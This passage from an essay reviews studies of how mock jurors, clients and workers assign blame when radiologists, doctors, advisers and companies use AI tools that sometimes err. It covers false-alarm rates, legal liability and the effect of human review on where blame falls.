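The alert raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and by 14 in the cancer case. When the AI also missed the abnormality, its result made no reliable difference to that share unless participants also learned its error rate. Learning the error rates lowered the share by a large amount in the brain bleed case. The drops in the cancer case were smaller and, with roughly 135 people in each group, could be due to chance.

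In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and sympathize more with the radiologist when they learn that the technology makes mistakes. This explanation fits the figure for false alarms better than the 1% figure, which makes the tool sound excellent. Participants may have reasoned that if such a good tool missed a bleed, it must have been hard to see.

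A lawyer could easily mislead a jury with that 1% unless jurors also know what share of bleeds the tool catches. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a bleed, and the tool flags ten of them along with ten healthy patients. Half of its flags are false alarms and about 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal, as in the experiment, but it misses half of all bleeds. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had a bleed, a tool with the same two error rates would catch 92% of them.

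Jurors have some reason to be harsher on a radiologist who overruled an alert, because the alert gave her a reason to look again. But they see only the alert that turned out to be right. She may have correctly overruled dozens of false alerts, which don't lead to lawsuits. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only 12 agreed that false alerts from their tool were rare enough to be acceptable.

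A radiologist who overrules an alert and is wrong may therefore be worse off in court than if she had never used the tool. If she accepts every alert, she is legally safer, but some patients will have further tests they don't need. Scan readers who took part in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* said that legal concerns made it difficult not to follow up what the AI flagged, and worried that false alarms could lead to invasive procedures with complications of their own. A hospital may be relying on the radiologist to filter out false alarms while the threat of a lawsuit discourages her from doing so.

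People judge treatment decisions in a similar way. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked Americans about a doctor who receives an AI recommendation on a chemotherapy dose and whose decision then harms the patient. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, doctors who followed a wrong recommendation to give the standard dose averaged 5.8, while those who rejected a correct recommendation to give it averaged 3.9.

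*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found a smaller gap among Americans, 5.5 against 4.7. The gap was about the same among 248 German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases. The AI's advice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a doctor who rejects the standard dose is also departing from normal practice. When the tool recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted its advice and doctors who rejected it got similar ratings.

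A hospital may be able to reduce the penalty radiologists face for overruling an AI alert by changing how they work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study in which 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% sided against her if she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. The extra reading didn't help the patient in the story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. An extra reading might help real patients, but a hospital could also adopt it mainly to look careful in court.

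### Advisers, clients and employers

Clients seem to judge a human expert by her mistakes even when an AI system corrects them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with an adviser. In half the versions, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. She then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from it. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

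Without AI, the adviser's mistake reduced average trust in her from 85 to 64 out of 100. When she asked the AI assistant to check, the mistake reduced trust from 83 to 67. This drop was somewhat smaller, but the difference could be due to chance. Catching the mistake did not increase trust in the assistant.

Kim and colleagues suggest that clients continue to hold the human expert responsible. But they measured trust, and a client can sensibly trust an adviser less after seeing her make an innocent mistake, without blaming her for it. The AI was also always right, so participants had little chance to learn how reliable it was. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for advisers who want to use such a check, since clients didn't clearly penalise them for needing the AI's help.

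Workers judging a mistake at work put more of the blame on the organisation. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a September survey of 514 Americans in industries such as manufacturing and construction. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, showed them a safety procedure containing a mistake. It told some that a person had written the procedure, others that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, and the rest that AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

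When the AI's unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed the company's leaders, another 28% blamed its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. The share who blamed leaders or the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. Tilo doesn't report who was blamed more after a review, but the reviewer is an obvious candidate.

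It may be fair to blame a company less if it arranged a proper review. But companies' leaders may think their reviews are better than they are. Among respondents whose workplaces used AI for safety documents, 74% of leaders said that someone independently reviewed the drafts, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Safety professionals would presumably do many of these reviews or know about them.

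### Whether users feel less responsible

If using AI makes people feel less responsible, they might check its work less, and a design that relies on their checking would become less safe. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* says there is growing evidence that AI does make people feel less responsible. But in the first study it describes, respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car. The problem was instead that those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over. Respondents' sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to do so.

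The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues also suggested that people can accept responsibility without doing what it requires. *Don't blame me* gives better evidence of a weakened sense of responsibility, but there the lack of a meaningful choice caused it. A doctor who is free to overrule her tool may not feel less responsible.

Doctors don't seem to think that using AI relieves them of responsibility. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others were unsure whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing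 it with the manufacturer. Expecting to be held liable isn't quite the same as feeling responsible, however.

### Why the results differ

People seem to blame mostly the user in the driving studies and mostly the organisation in the workplace survey. Part of the difference comes from the questions. Beckers and colleagues asked participants to rate each party separately, so a participant could hold both the driver and the manufacturer fully responsible. The mock jurors could judge only the radiologist, though some might have preferred to blame the hospital for giving her too many scans.

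However, adding a company to the list of options doesn't always shift the blame. Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues could hold the manufacturer responsible but still chose mainly the driver. But a private driver has no employer, whereas the workers could blame the people who decide how their company checks its documents. A better comparison would be an experiment about a paid test driver like Rafaela Vasquez that included her employer as an option.

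People may also blame whoever had the job of catching the error. The drivers had that job, but apparently nobody was assigned to check the unreviewed safety document, so respondents blamed those who should have assigned someone. This would also explain why respondents blamed the machine less when a person monitored it, and blamed leaders and safety departments less when someone had reviewed the draft. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies varied whether the reviewer had enough time or knowledge to do the job.

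What respondents know about the difficulty of the task also affects their judgments, and the kind of knowledge seems to matter. Learning that half of the tool's alerts were false made many mock jurors more lenient, probably because they realized that a careful radiologist could also have overruled the alert. Participants in the driving study knew that the driver was less able to react, but many may have seen this as her own failing. Beckers and colleagues could test this by telling participants how often attentive drivers fail to take over in time.

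Even a consistent pattern of blame wouldn't show who deserves it. But the participants' judgments matter because people like them serve on juries, and companies consider what a jury might do when deciding whether to settle. If merely naming a reviewer reduces the blame on a company, the company can benefit from appointing one even if she catches almost no errors.
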